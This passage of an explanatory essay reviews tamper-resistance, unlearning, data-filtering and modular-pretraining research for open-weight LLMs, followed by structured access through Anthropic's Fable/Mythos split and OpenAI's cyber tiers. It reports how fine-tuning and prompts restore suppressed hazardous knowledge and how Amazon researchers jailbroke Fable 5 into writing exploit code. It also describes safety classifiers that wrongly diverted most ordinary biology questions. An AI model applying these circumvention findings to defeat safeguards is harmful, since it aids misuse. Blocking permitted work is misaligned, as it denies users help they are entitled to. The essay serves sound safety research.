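Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined TAR and a related method, RepNoise, which pushes activations on harmful requests towards noise at every layer. The developers of RepNoise had reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues used the same model, code and data, but let randomness vary between runs, which the original test had held fixed. In two of the test's settings, the worst of five runs left the model about as harmful as one with no defence. TAR also failed when they reran three of its original attacks with different random seeds.

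An attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once, so a safeguard that usually works can still be weak. Qi and colleagues want developers to specify which attacks a safeguard resists, much as a burglar-proof safe's rating specifies which tools it withstands and for how many minutes. They also acknowledge both methods as early efforts that might still make attacks harder in some cases.

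Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then tried to restore it with eleven kinds of attack. The table gives their results for the three methods described above. The last column comes from a test of how well a model answers in conversation.

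| Treatment | WMDP-Bio score before tampering | After the most effective tampering | Conversation score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 36% | 1.2 |

Circuit breaking had the best balance of forgetting and usefulness before tampering, but tampering removed nearly all of its effect. No method that kept the model useful withstood more than 16 steps of fine-tuning, and for six of the eight methods a single step restored over 25 percentage points. TAR resisted tampering well, but the model could barely hold a conversation, so Che and colleagues did not consider its resistance remarkable.

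Two later studies used the weights that TAR's developers had published, and both found serious damage. This makes it less likely that the earlier results were due to poor training by the earlier researchers, who had trained most of their TAR models themselves.

*TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) scored models at regular intervals throughout an attack instead of only at the end. The score was a model's error rate on WMDP-Bio multiplied by its accuracy on general tests, so a model scored well only if it stayed ignorant of the hazardous material and capable at everything else. Circuit breaking scored 0.297. Latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations during training to make it more robust, scored 0.321. TAR scored 0.145, the lowest of the eleven models tested. A similar Llama model with no tamper defence scored 0.316, and two small models without one beat all three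 defended models. Each test had only 100 questions, so the small differences mean little, but TAR's gap is too wide to dismiss for that reason.

The other study, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, first released in February 2026), tests whether models keep refusing harmful requests after tampering. It does not test the removal of knowledge. Hossain and colleagues subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering and searched for the most damaging version of each. They excluded any version that lowered a model's score on a general exam by more than 10%, since a broken model is little use to an attacker. An automated judge then scored the answers to harmful requests from 0, for a refusal, to 1, for full and specific help. Under the worst tampering, all 21 models scored above 0.74.

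Five of those models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. TAR ranked first among them, with a worst-case score of 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. An extension of circuit breaking came next at 0.87, barely better than no defence, and the remaining defences, including circuit breaking itself, generally failed. But even before any tampering, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on the general exam, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

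Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models. TAR reduced the average score under malicious tampering from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two other defences severely damaged the Llama models' general abilities, yet the models still scored 0.70 or higher under tampering. The larger model was no more resistant. Under the same attack, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.93 and its 8-billion-parameter counterpart scored 0.83.

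Casper and colleagues describe the same gap between developers' tests and independent ones across the field. Developers often report that a defence withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues reckon that no method has withstood more than several hundred steps of fine-tuning in independent tests.

### Hidden or deleted

The leading explanation for these results is that the methods hide knowledge instead of deleting it. Qi and colleagues conclude that models often retain supposedly unlearned information in forms that are easy to recover.

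The main evidence that the model still has the knowledge is how quickly it recovers. One step of fine-tuning exposes a model to a single batch of text, which is very little to learn a subject from but could be enough to restore access to something the model already knows. The evidence is imperfect because Che and colleagues fine-tuned on biology papers, which could have taught the model some of what it needed.

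Che and colleagues' tests with prompts avoid that problem because a prompt leaves the weights unchanged. They designed each prompt to work on any question, so it could not simply contain the answers. The best prompt raised the RMU model's WMDP-Bio score from 26% to 34%. For Erasure of Language Memory, the score rose from 24% to 38%. At least some of the knowledge must therefore have remained in these models. Prompts raised the circuit-breaking model's score by only two points, so for that method the argument depends on how quickly fine-tuning worked.

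Kuo and colleagues reach the same conclusion about refusals. Using simple attacks without fine-tuning, they got models protected by TAR or SEAM to comply with 16% to 96% of harmful requests, depending on the model and the test.

The training objectives make this outcome unsurprising. RMU's forget loss depends only on the activations at one layer, so it doesn't require the weights to lose the information. The easiest way to satisfy it may be a small change to the weights that redirects those activations and leaves most of the stored knowledge intact. A later change of similar size can then undo the redirection.

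Locking dangerous knowledge inside a model could still work if the knowledge were hard enough to recover. Low-enriched uranium keeps all of its uranium-235 and is still a useful safeguard, because few countries can enrich it. Proponents can fairly say they are asking only for a similar barrier. So far, however, the methods that leave a model useful have made the hidden knowledge only slightly harder to recover.

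It is also unclear whether better methods could add much more. Casper and colleagues raise the possibility that no treatment after training can deeply remove some kinds of knowledge, though nobody has shown this. A proper comparison needs a model that never learned the subject, to show how long learning it from scratch takes.

### The reply: stronger rehearsals

Researchers are still working on the approach, and some are refining RMU. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a variant that adapts the strength c to the size of the activations it must displace, and *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) still uses RMU and this variant as starting points. Casper and colleagues suggest running tamper-resistance training for much longer, or during pretraining, and simulating a wider range of attacks. They also suggest studying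 models that are truly ignorant of a subject and designing training objectives that make other models resemble them.

The most direct reply to the critics came in June 2026. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) blames the earlier failures on rehearsals that were too short. TAR simulates a new attack for every adjustment of the weights, so long attacks become unaffordable. The paper's method, PATCHER, runs one long attack and records the total change it made to the weights, δ. It then reuses δ for many adjustments before running a new attack. The defender minimises

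a × L_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − a) × L_safe(θ)

where L_safe is the model's error in giving safe answers to harmful requests. The first term asks the model to answer safely even after the recorded attack has shifted its weights, and the second asks it to answer safely when nobody has attacked it. The number a sets the balance.

The paper supports this with a mathematical bound. Training against a simulated attack of T_sim steps gives only an approximation to the adjustment that would best resist a real attack of T_real steps. If the two attacks use the same data and the rehearsal is no longer than the real attack, then

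relative error ≤ η × (M₋ × T_real + M₊ × G × (T_real − T_sim)) + smaller terms

Here η is the size of each step, and M₋, M₊ and G describe how the model's errors respond to changes in the weights. A longer rehearsal shrinks the second term, but the first term remains and grows with the length of the real attack. The theory therefore offers less assurance against longer attacks, though an upper limit on the error doesn't prove that they will succeed.

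PATCHER did much better than its rivals in its developers' tests. After a standard attack, a model with 1.5 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 18.2% of the requests in one benchmark when trained with PATCHER, compared with 56.0% with ordinary safety training. PATCHER cut the rate by more than half on two other benchmarks. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training on all three. PATCHER is also still quick, taking 2.25 hours compared with one hour for ordinary safety training.

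Results from Hossain and colleagues give some support to the idea that a rehearsal has to match the attack. When they tuned a defence called Booster against a deliberately weakened attack, Booster reduced one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every defence tuned this way left a score of at least 0.82. Longer rehearsals might narrow that difference, but the attacker chooses the attack after the developer has finished rehearsing.

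PATCHER has the same weakness when the attack is unfamiliar. When the attack data came from one source not used in training, the rate of harmful answers on the first benchmark was 71.4%, only slightly below the 76.1% for ordinary safety training. The protection also weakened as the attacker used more data, and beyond a certain point, longer rehearsal helped little. The developers tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, while Mistral Large 4 has a trillion. PATCHER also trains a model to keep refusing without trying to remove its hazardous knowledge, which is still in the weights if the refusals fail.

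## The case for never teaching the model dangerous knowledge

Safety treatments applied after training mostly leave hazardous knowledge in the weights, where a little fine-tuning can recover it. Developers can instead filter a hazardous subject out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. Anyone who wants to add that knowledge must then find suitable text and train the model on it, which should take much more work. Data filtering is currently the strongest candidate for an AI denaturant.

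### Filtering out documents

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough public test of the idea. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens, a stage called annealing, included a larger share of scientific papers and instructional text. The models had the same design but differed in what the researchers had removed from the training text.

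The filter had two stages. The first was a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had picked out of 15,231 papers on biology close to weapons research. Documents with at least two of the terms went on to the second stage, a small classifier that estimated how likely each one was to contain the unwanted material. Fewer than 10% of documents reached the classifier, so filtering all the text added only 0.83% to the computing that training required.

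On its own, the list caught 98% of the relevant documents in one test, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Its terms included "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells".

O'Brien and colleagues still used the list alone for their strong filter, because they preferred removing too much to removing too little. It removed 8.42% of the documents in pretraining and 9.36% in annealing. Their weak filter was the same in pretraining but added the classifier in annealing, where it removed 4.96%. They replaced the removed documents with other text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

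The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice quiz used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, and found that a model could beat guessing without that knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. Three other language models all got the same 32% of the questions right when shown only the options. The researchers therefore also scored the models they were testing on the remaining questions, and on a version with no options, where a model gets a point if it assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong ones. Guessing scores 25% on each version.

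| Model | WMDP-Bio, all questions | Harder questions only | No options shown | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 34.7% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 33.9% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the questions came without answer options. They stayed above chance on the multiple-choice versions, which could reflect either leftover knowledge or skill at eliminating wrong answers. Filtering hardly changed general ability. The weakly filtered model's higher average comes almost entirely from one reading test, so it is not good evidence that filtering improves a model.

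The unfiltered model had little knowledge to remove. It scored 53% on the full quiz, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size trained on far more text, scored 72%. These results don't show whether the same filter would leave a much stronger model with as little dangerous knowledge.

### Teaching the subject back

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to undo the filtering. They fine-tuned the models on 24,453 papers about the hazardous topics, including some used to write the quiz questions, so the text suited the quiz unusually well. The fine-tuning lasted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more steps than in any comparable test they could find. The filtered models resisted it better than unfiltered models with circuit breaking, the best of the earlier defences. O'Brien and colleagues reported a more than tenfold improvement over methods applied after training.

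Some of the knowledge may still have come back. The paper shows the recovery as curves and does not state final scores. It claims that filtering did better than the alternatives, and it describes its safeguards as "not unbreakable". On the harder questions, the filtered models started only about nine points below the unfiltered one, so regaining those points would have undone the filter completely.

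The attack was small for a well-equipped group. It took about 17 hours on two chips and used 305 million tokens, roughly 0.06% of each model's training data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good text to be harder to get than computing power, because an attacker would have to assemble expert documents on a subject that experts are careful about.

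When the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on Wikipedia articles, the models' scores on hazardous biology stayed the same, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. This is a considerable advantage for open-weight models, because many people fine-tune them for legitimate reasons and could otherwise remove a safeguard by accident.

### What ignorance doesn't prevent

A model can use information it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. A model with a search tool could find such text by itself.

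The researchers note that a person who can search for hazardous text could read it directly, so the model may add little. This argument is reasonable for looking up facts, which is what their questions tested, but less convincing for a capable model that can explain a difficult paper to a novice or combine information from several papers.

Circuit breaking helped here because it made models worse at both remembering the subject and using the abstracts. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking were also harder to break with prompts than models with only one. But no combination withstood fine-tuning followed by the open-book test.

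O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model falsehoods. They had another language model write two versions of the hazardous papers, one with errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice and one that was close to nonsense. They mixed these into the annealing data, expecting that a misinformed model would be harder to teach than an ignorant one. The rewritten papers made the models slightly slower to relearn on the multiple-choice test, but on other tests they raised the models' scores more often than they lowered them.

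The false biology in the rewritten papers could not have taught the models true biology, so the papers probably helped them guess better by making them familiar with the field's vocabulary. The researchers also suspect that they corrupted each paper separately and so never gave the models a consistent set of false beliefs. Their negative result applies to this way of producing misinformation, and a more coherent attempt might do better.

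Filtering seems to work for facts but not for attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues examined a 1.7-billion-parameter model that another group had trained on text without toxic and harmful content. Fine-tuning undid this model's good behavior nearly as easily as an unfiltered model's, and the filtered model was more vulnerable to prompts full of bad examples. Their explanation is that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, whereas a model can be rude or agree to a harmful request without any specific knowledge.

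Casper and colleagues find a similar pattern in the wider literature, with some failures on facts too. Filtering worked for whole fields of science but not for some narrower topics. A filter for OpenAI's gpt-oss models was also ineffective. The reasons are hard to determine because developers rarely publish how much text they removed or how much computing they used to find it. Casper and colleagues also leave open whether filtering can limit hacking skills, which overlap heavily with computer defence, and whether a larger model could work out a missing subject from the harmless text around it.

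### Filtering out words

When an otherwise harmless document contains a few hazardous sentences, a document filter must keep or remove all of it. Language models can learn from such fragments. In 2019, Radford and others found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had learned some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens and kept the rest of the document.

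They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring. They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, the field closest to it. They first needed a way to label individual words, since "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. They used an existing tool that breaks a language model's activations into thousands of interpretable features, found 600 features related to medicine, and marked the words that activated them. They then used these labels to train a small classifier that reads the text on both sides of each word.

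A language model normally learns by predicting every token from the ones before it. In the gentler version of token filtering, the developer leaves the medical tokens in the text but gives the model no credit for predicting them:

loss = − sum over all tokens of mₜ × log p(xₜ given the tokens before it)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, p is the probability the model gave it, and mₜ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. The medical words stay in the context when the model predicts later tokens, so it may still learn something from them. The stricter version also replaces each medical token with a blank marker, which hides the word but makes the surrounding text less coherent.

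Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. With strict token filtering, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering also reduced the models' ability in biology less than document filtering did.

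The largest token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology and equally well in other subjects. A judge model rated their answers to common health questions at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. One answer stated that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

The fine-tuning result was less dramatic than the factor of 7,000. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text each model needed to match the unfiltered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, models trained with strict token filtering needed 13 times as much as models treated with RMU, the method that scrambles activations after training. Models trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much. Larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover, relative to the size of their pretraining, under every method, including filtering. The decline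 was steepest for RMU, so filtering's advantage over it grew with model size.

Filtering a subject out of the training data can make it easier to train a model to refuse questions about that subject, even though the model has to recognize those questions to refuse them. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model with strict token filtering refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and rarely refused others. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. They think that token-filtered models learn to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. This works for a single forbidden subject, but these models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not easily allow neurology and forbid infectious disease.

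### Confining a subject to removable weights

Filtering depends on finding the hazardous text, and no classifier finds all of it. Filtering also produces only a model without the knowledge, so a developer that wants a knowledgeable version for hospitals or vaccine researchers has to pretrain another one. Knowledge localisation addresses both problems. The developer trains the model on everything but steers knowledge of one subject into a small set of weights, which it can later delete.

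*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the basic technique. Training text can normally change any weight in the network, but gradient routing lets the developer choose which weights each piece of text can change. In one experiment, the researchers directed everything a model learned from predicting the word "California" to one of its internal dimensions. Related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same dimension, although nobody had labelled them. The researchers call this absorption, and it is the main reason to prefer localisation to filtering. If what a model learns about a subject tends to collect in the same weights, deleting those weights also removes what it learned from documents the labels missed.

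Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version and tried to remove biology from a model that had trained on English Wikipedia. The model had 254 million parameters, of which they set aside a small group for biology. Their procedure was:

1. When the model reads an article labelled as biology, training may change only the biology weights.
2. When it reads an article that is clearly about something else, the biology weights are off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
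3. When the label is uncertain, training proceeds as usual and may change any weight.
4. At the end, the developer sets the biology weights to zero.

At the same level of general knowledge, localisation removed more biology than filtering out the biology articles did, and more than a broader filter that also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. It needed about 5 to 6% more computing to reach the same general performance. When fine-tuned on biology, the localised model and the broadly filtered one each needed 92 million tokens to recover, the narrowly filtered one needed 85 million, and a model with RMU needed 13 million.

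They measured absorption directly in a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the Spanish weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish. This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. But these models are tiny, and Spanish is much easier to tell apart from English than hazardous biology is from ordinary biology.

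Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. They add a small module for each subject to every layer of the network. Where h is the input to a layer, the output is

output = E₁(h) + m₂ × E₂(h) + m₃ × E₃(h) + ...

E₁ is the large general-purpose part, which is always on. The others are the modules, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. During training, text on a subject always changes that subject's module and only sometimes changes the general part. With four modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, a single training run gives 16 combinations of modules turned on or off.

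Roland and colleagues tested five of these combinations in a model with 800 million parameters. The results were close to those of five separately filtered models and took a fifth of the training compute. Fine-tuning on about half a million tokens restored the missing subjects no more easily than it did in the filtered models. The method's results stayed close to those of filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

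The benefit of absorption appeared when the researchers labelled only half the data. They scored each model by the fraction of ordinary training that would have produced the same performance on the removed subjects. Filtering scored 0.85, removing very little because the unlabelled half still taught the subjects. The modular model scored 0.60, which is much better but still far from ignorance. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models learn mostly general language, which helps with every subject, so the gap becomes wide only in larger models.

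Before publishing the weights, a developer would have to delete a module rather than switch it off, since Roland and colleagues could fully restore a subject by turning its module back on. The complete model would still exist on the developer's servers. The 1946 plan had the same problem, since only dangerous plants could make denatured fuel. Filtering avoids this problem because it never produces a dangerous model, but it leaves no knowledgeable version for the people who need one.

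Neither group has tested its method on a model that can do anything dangerous. Both mainly measured how well models predict text, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether later training, such as turning the model into an assistant, would blur the separation. They also warn that no method can cleanly separate abilities that overlap too much.

### Training against the subject

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) uses the hazardous documents that a developer filters out of its training data, which would otherwise go unused. The method interrupts pretraining at regular intervals to make the model worse at predicting those documents, so that the model learns everything else while being repeatedly trained away from the hazardous subject.

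They again used medicine as the stand-in. A classifier ranked the documents by medical content, and they removed the top-ranked ones until these made up 20% of the tokens. After every 50 ordinary steps of pretraining, they took one suppression step on the most medical of the removed documents. In its simplest form, the two kinds of step are

ordinary step: θ → θ − η × ∇L(θ) on the remaining text

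suppression step: θ → θ + c × η × ∇L(θ) on medical text

where θ is the weights, η the step size, ∇L the gradient and c the strength of the suppression. The only change in direction is the plus sign, which makes the model's error on medical text go up. After training, this crude method tends to damage a model's general abilities. During pretraining, the ordinary steps keep repairing that damage. Glarou and Jaggi tried six more elaborate ways of suppressing the subject in small models, and none gave a better balance between resistance and general performance.

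They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many tokens this took. They applied RMU on top of document filtering.

| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Filtering plus RMU | Token filtering | DETER | DETER compared with document filtering | DETER's tokens as a share of pretraining |
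|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.17 million | 0.16 million | 0.39 million | 3 times | 0.017% |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.18 million | 0.47 million | 4 times | 0.010% |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 0.18 million | 1.58 million | 14 times | 0.015% |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 0.23 million | 2.09 million | 20 times | 0.010% |

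At the largest size, DETER raised the requirement from 0.10 million to 2.09 million tokens and barely affected how well the model predicted general text. It hurt biology slightly more than document filtering did, but less than token filtering did. This is an impressive result for a method that reuses discarded text and changes little else about pretraining.

The twentyfold ratio is large partly because the baseline is so small. The papers in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment averaged about 6,200 tokens, so undoing filtering alone took the equivalent of 16 papers, and undoing DETER took about 335. At that experiment's fine-tuning speed, training on 335 papers would take less than ten minutes, whereas the 1946 scientists hoped for a delay of one to three years.

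The last column of the table also qualifies the apparent improvement with scale. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model was trained on nine times as many tokens as the smallest. DETER's requirement grew about fivefold over the same range. As a share of pretraining, it stayed at about 0.01 to 0.02%, while the share for document filtering fell from about 0.006% to 0.0005%. So DETER's requirement roughly kept pace with model size, and much of its growing lead came about because filtering's requirement did not.

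However, these token counts probably understate how long it takes to relearn medicine. The unfiltered model had learned its medicine from web pages, but the test measured how well a model predicts research papers. A little fine-tuning on research papers could therefore close much of the gap between a filtered model and the unfiltered one by teaching the filtered model their style. Shilov and colleagues, who used Wikipedia articles throughout, needed 85 to 92 million tokens, more than 2% of pretraining, to undo filtering in a model a quarter of the size. Glarou and Jaggi also checked medical question-answering benchmarks and continued fine-tuning to 0.08% of pretraining, about eight times the amount in the table. At that point, the largest DETER model still did worse on medical questions than the document-filtered one, but it no longer did worse than the token-filtered one.

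How much a factor of 20 matters therefore depends on how scarce the text is. Anyone can download 335 medical papers as easily as 16. But if only a few dozen useful documents are available on a weapons subject, needing 20 times as much text could mean there isn't enough. O'Brien and colleagues note that how the effort of assembling such text relates to the success of fine-tuning on it is still poorly understood. DETER's developers have so far tested it only on medicine.

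## The case for sharing use of a model while keeping its weights

Anyone who downloads a model can spend as long as they like trying to undo what its developer did to the weights. Structured access avoids this problem because the provider keeps the weights.

### Lending the tool

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named this approach and made the general argument for it. AI researchers were then debating which code, weights and findings to publish, but Shevlane thought it was more important to ask how to structure people's access to the technology. A trained model is information that people can inspect, copy and share, but it is also a tool when run on a suitable computer. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file, much as a keycard lets someone use certain rooms in a building.

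Shevlane doubted that developers could get the same result by publishing only part of the information, because he saw no "sweet spot" where users know enough for the beneficial uses but too little for the harmful ones. Microsoft researchers, for example, worried that their chatbot DialoGPT gave offensive answers, so they published it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either got no text or found substitute code online and had the whole chatbot. OpenAI at first published only the smaller versions of GPT-2, believing they would be less useful for writing fake news, but these versions were also worse at most other things.

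Data filtering is an attempt to find that sweet spot, and for some subjects it has come closer than Shevlane's argument suggests. But everybody gets the same filtered model. A provider that keeps the weights can help a vaccine researcher and refuse a terrorist.

Structured access relies on two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what. To stop a language model from giving medical diagnoses, for instance, a developer could remove medical text from the training data or turn away customers who want the model for diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around these limits by altering the model or building their own version.

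Shevlane considered enforcing both sets of controls on the user's own machine, by encrypting the weights or designing models to break when fine-tuned. He called this "an uphill struggle" and preferred a cloud service, where the provider can require a login, limit the number of requests, offer different users different abilities and change the rules later. His main example was OpenAI's service for GPT-3, for which OpenAI generally allowed some uses, banned others and judged the rest case by case.

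Users of such a service can't freely study or modify the model. Shevlane proposed ways to allow some of this while the provider keeps the weights. A provider could let customers fine-tune the model after checking what they wanted to change, or run a researcher's analysis software on the private model and send back the results. For laboratories that couldn't afford to run such a service, he suggested a shared hub that would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who could use what.

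### Why this is custody

Structured access leaves a model's dangerous abilities intact, so safety depends on how well the provider vets users, refuses harmful requests and responds to misuse. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), OpenAI began in April 2026 to focus less on restricting what its models can do and more on verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

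The Atomic Development Authority would have owned the reactor fuel it leased, but a government could have broken the lease and kept the fuel, so the fuel also had to be denatured. An AI provider's service is more like the electricity from the dangerous reactors that the Authority planned to run itself. Customers use the model without holding its weights, just as the Authority's customers would have received power without holding the plutonium.

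AI custody is tighter than the 1946 lease in this respect but looser in another, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place, so the owner may not notice. The Authority would have been an international public body with a monopoly, while today's custodians of AI models are private companies competing for customers.

### One model under two names

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, tried an ambitious version of structured access in June 2026. In April, under a scheme called Project Glasswing, it had begun offering Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a small group of organisations that defend critical software. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. Early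 in June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a general release would need safeguards that it and, to its knowledge, all other developers had "yet to develop".

On 9 June Anthropic announced that its safeguards were now good enough, and released one underlying model under two names. The public got Claude Fable 5, and Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, which had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones.

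Fable 5 depends on classifiers, separate AI systems that check for potential misuse during use. If they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt at distillation, the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the service tells the user. To let fewer harmful requests through, Anthropic set the classifiers to also catch many that were probably harmless.

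The classifiers sent requests to the weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic says that in the rest, Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. For either model, Anthropic charged $10 for every million tokens that a customer sent in and $50 for every million that the model produced, which was under half of what it charged for Mythos Preview. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on these models, including business customers' traffic, for 30 days to help detect attacks spread over many requests. It promised not to train models on this data.

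Before the launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. In more than 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior. Another outside tester sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, and the model complied with none of them, even when the tester used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. The UK AI Security Institute did make progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test.

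Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely, so it aims to make them slow and difficult enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. The 1946 committee also hoped for delay and warning. A custodian is well placed to get the warning because attempts to beat the classifiers take place on its service.

The 5% figure measures how often the classifiers fired, whether or not they were right. Later changes suggest that many of the alarms were false, at least in biology. At launch, Fable 5 sent almost all biology questions to the weaker model. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier to allow everyday health and educational questions, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). If the newly allowed questions are harmless, most of the original biology fallbacks were false alarms. Fable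 5 still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that it was not yet usable for professional biology research.

### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began before Fable 5 came out. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes its three levels of access as of May. The public got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Vetted defenders got the same model with fewer refusals, for tasks such as analysing malware and checking that fixes work. A smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which would also help with authorised test attacks on a customer's own systems. OpenAI still blocked requests for help with acts such as stealing passwords or attacking other people's systems.

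The two companies divided access in slightly different ways. Anthropic describes Fable and Mythos as the same model with different safeguards. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more permissive but did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. In both cases, the public model already had most of the dangerous ability, and the company vetted people before letting them use it.

OpenAI also required vetted users to protect their accounts against phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving up a login. This protection matters more when access depends on identity, because whoever takes over a vetted account gets its privileges.

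### Eighteen days without Fable

On 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign person access to Fable or Mythos without an export licence. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). The department imposed the requirement through an "is-informed letter", which tells a particular firm that it needs a licence. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls the extension of export controls to AI models, and to access to them, unprecedented.

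Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter had arrived at 5:21 that afternoon with no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the government had heard of a jailbreak.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later gave a fuller account. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested other models and found that many weaker ones, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the bypass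 minor, but comparing Fable 5's output with what other models can do is the right way to judge how much the bypass added.

The government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June and withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* gives the same end date. In a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required". Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

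By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests. The company had also promised the government early access to major new models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

### The current models

Anthropic has replaced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 twice since June and has kept the same division between them.

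| | Version 5 (June 2026) | Version 5.1 (September 2026) | Version 5.2 (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens, input and output | $10 and $50 | $10 and $50, with a discount on repeated input | $8 and $40 |
| Who could use Mythos at launch | Glasswing partners | A set of US organisations | Vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists |
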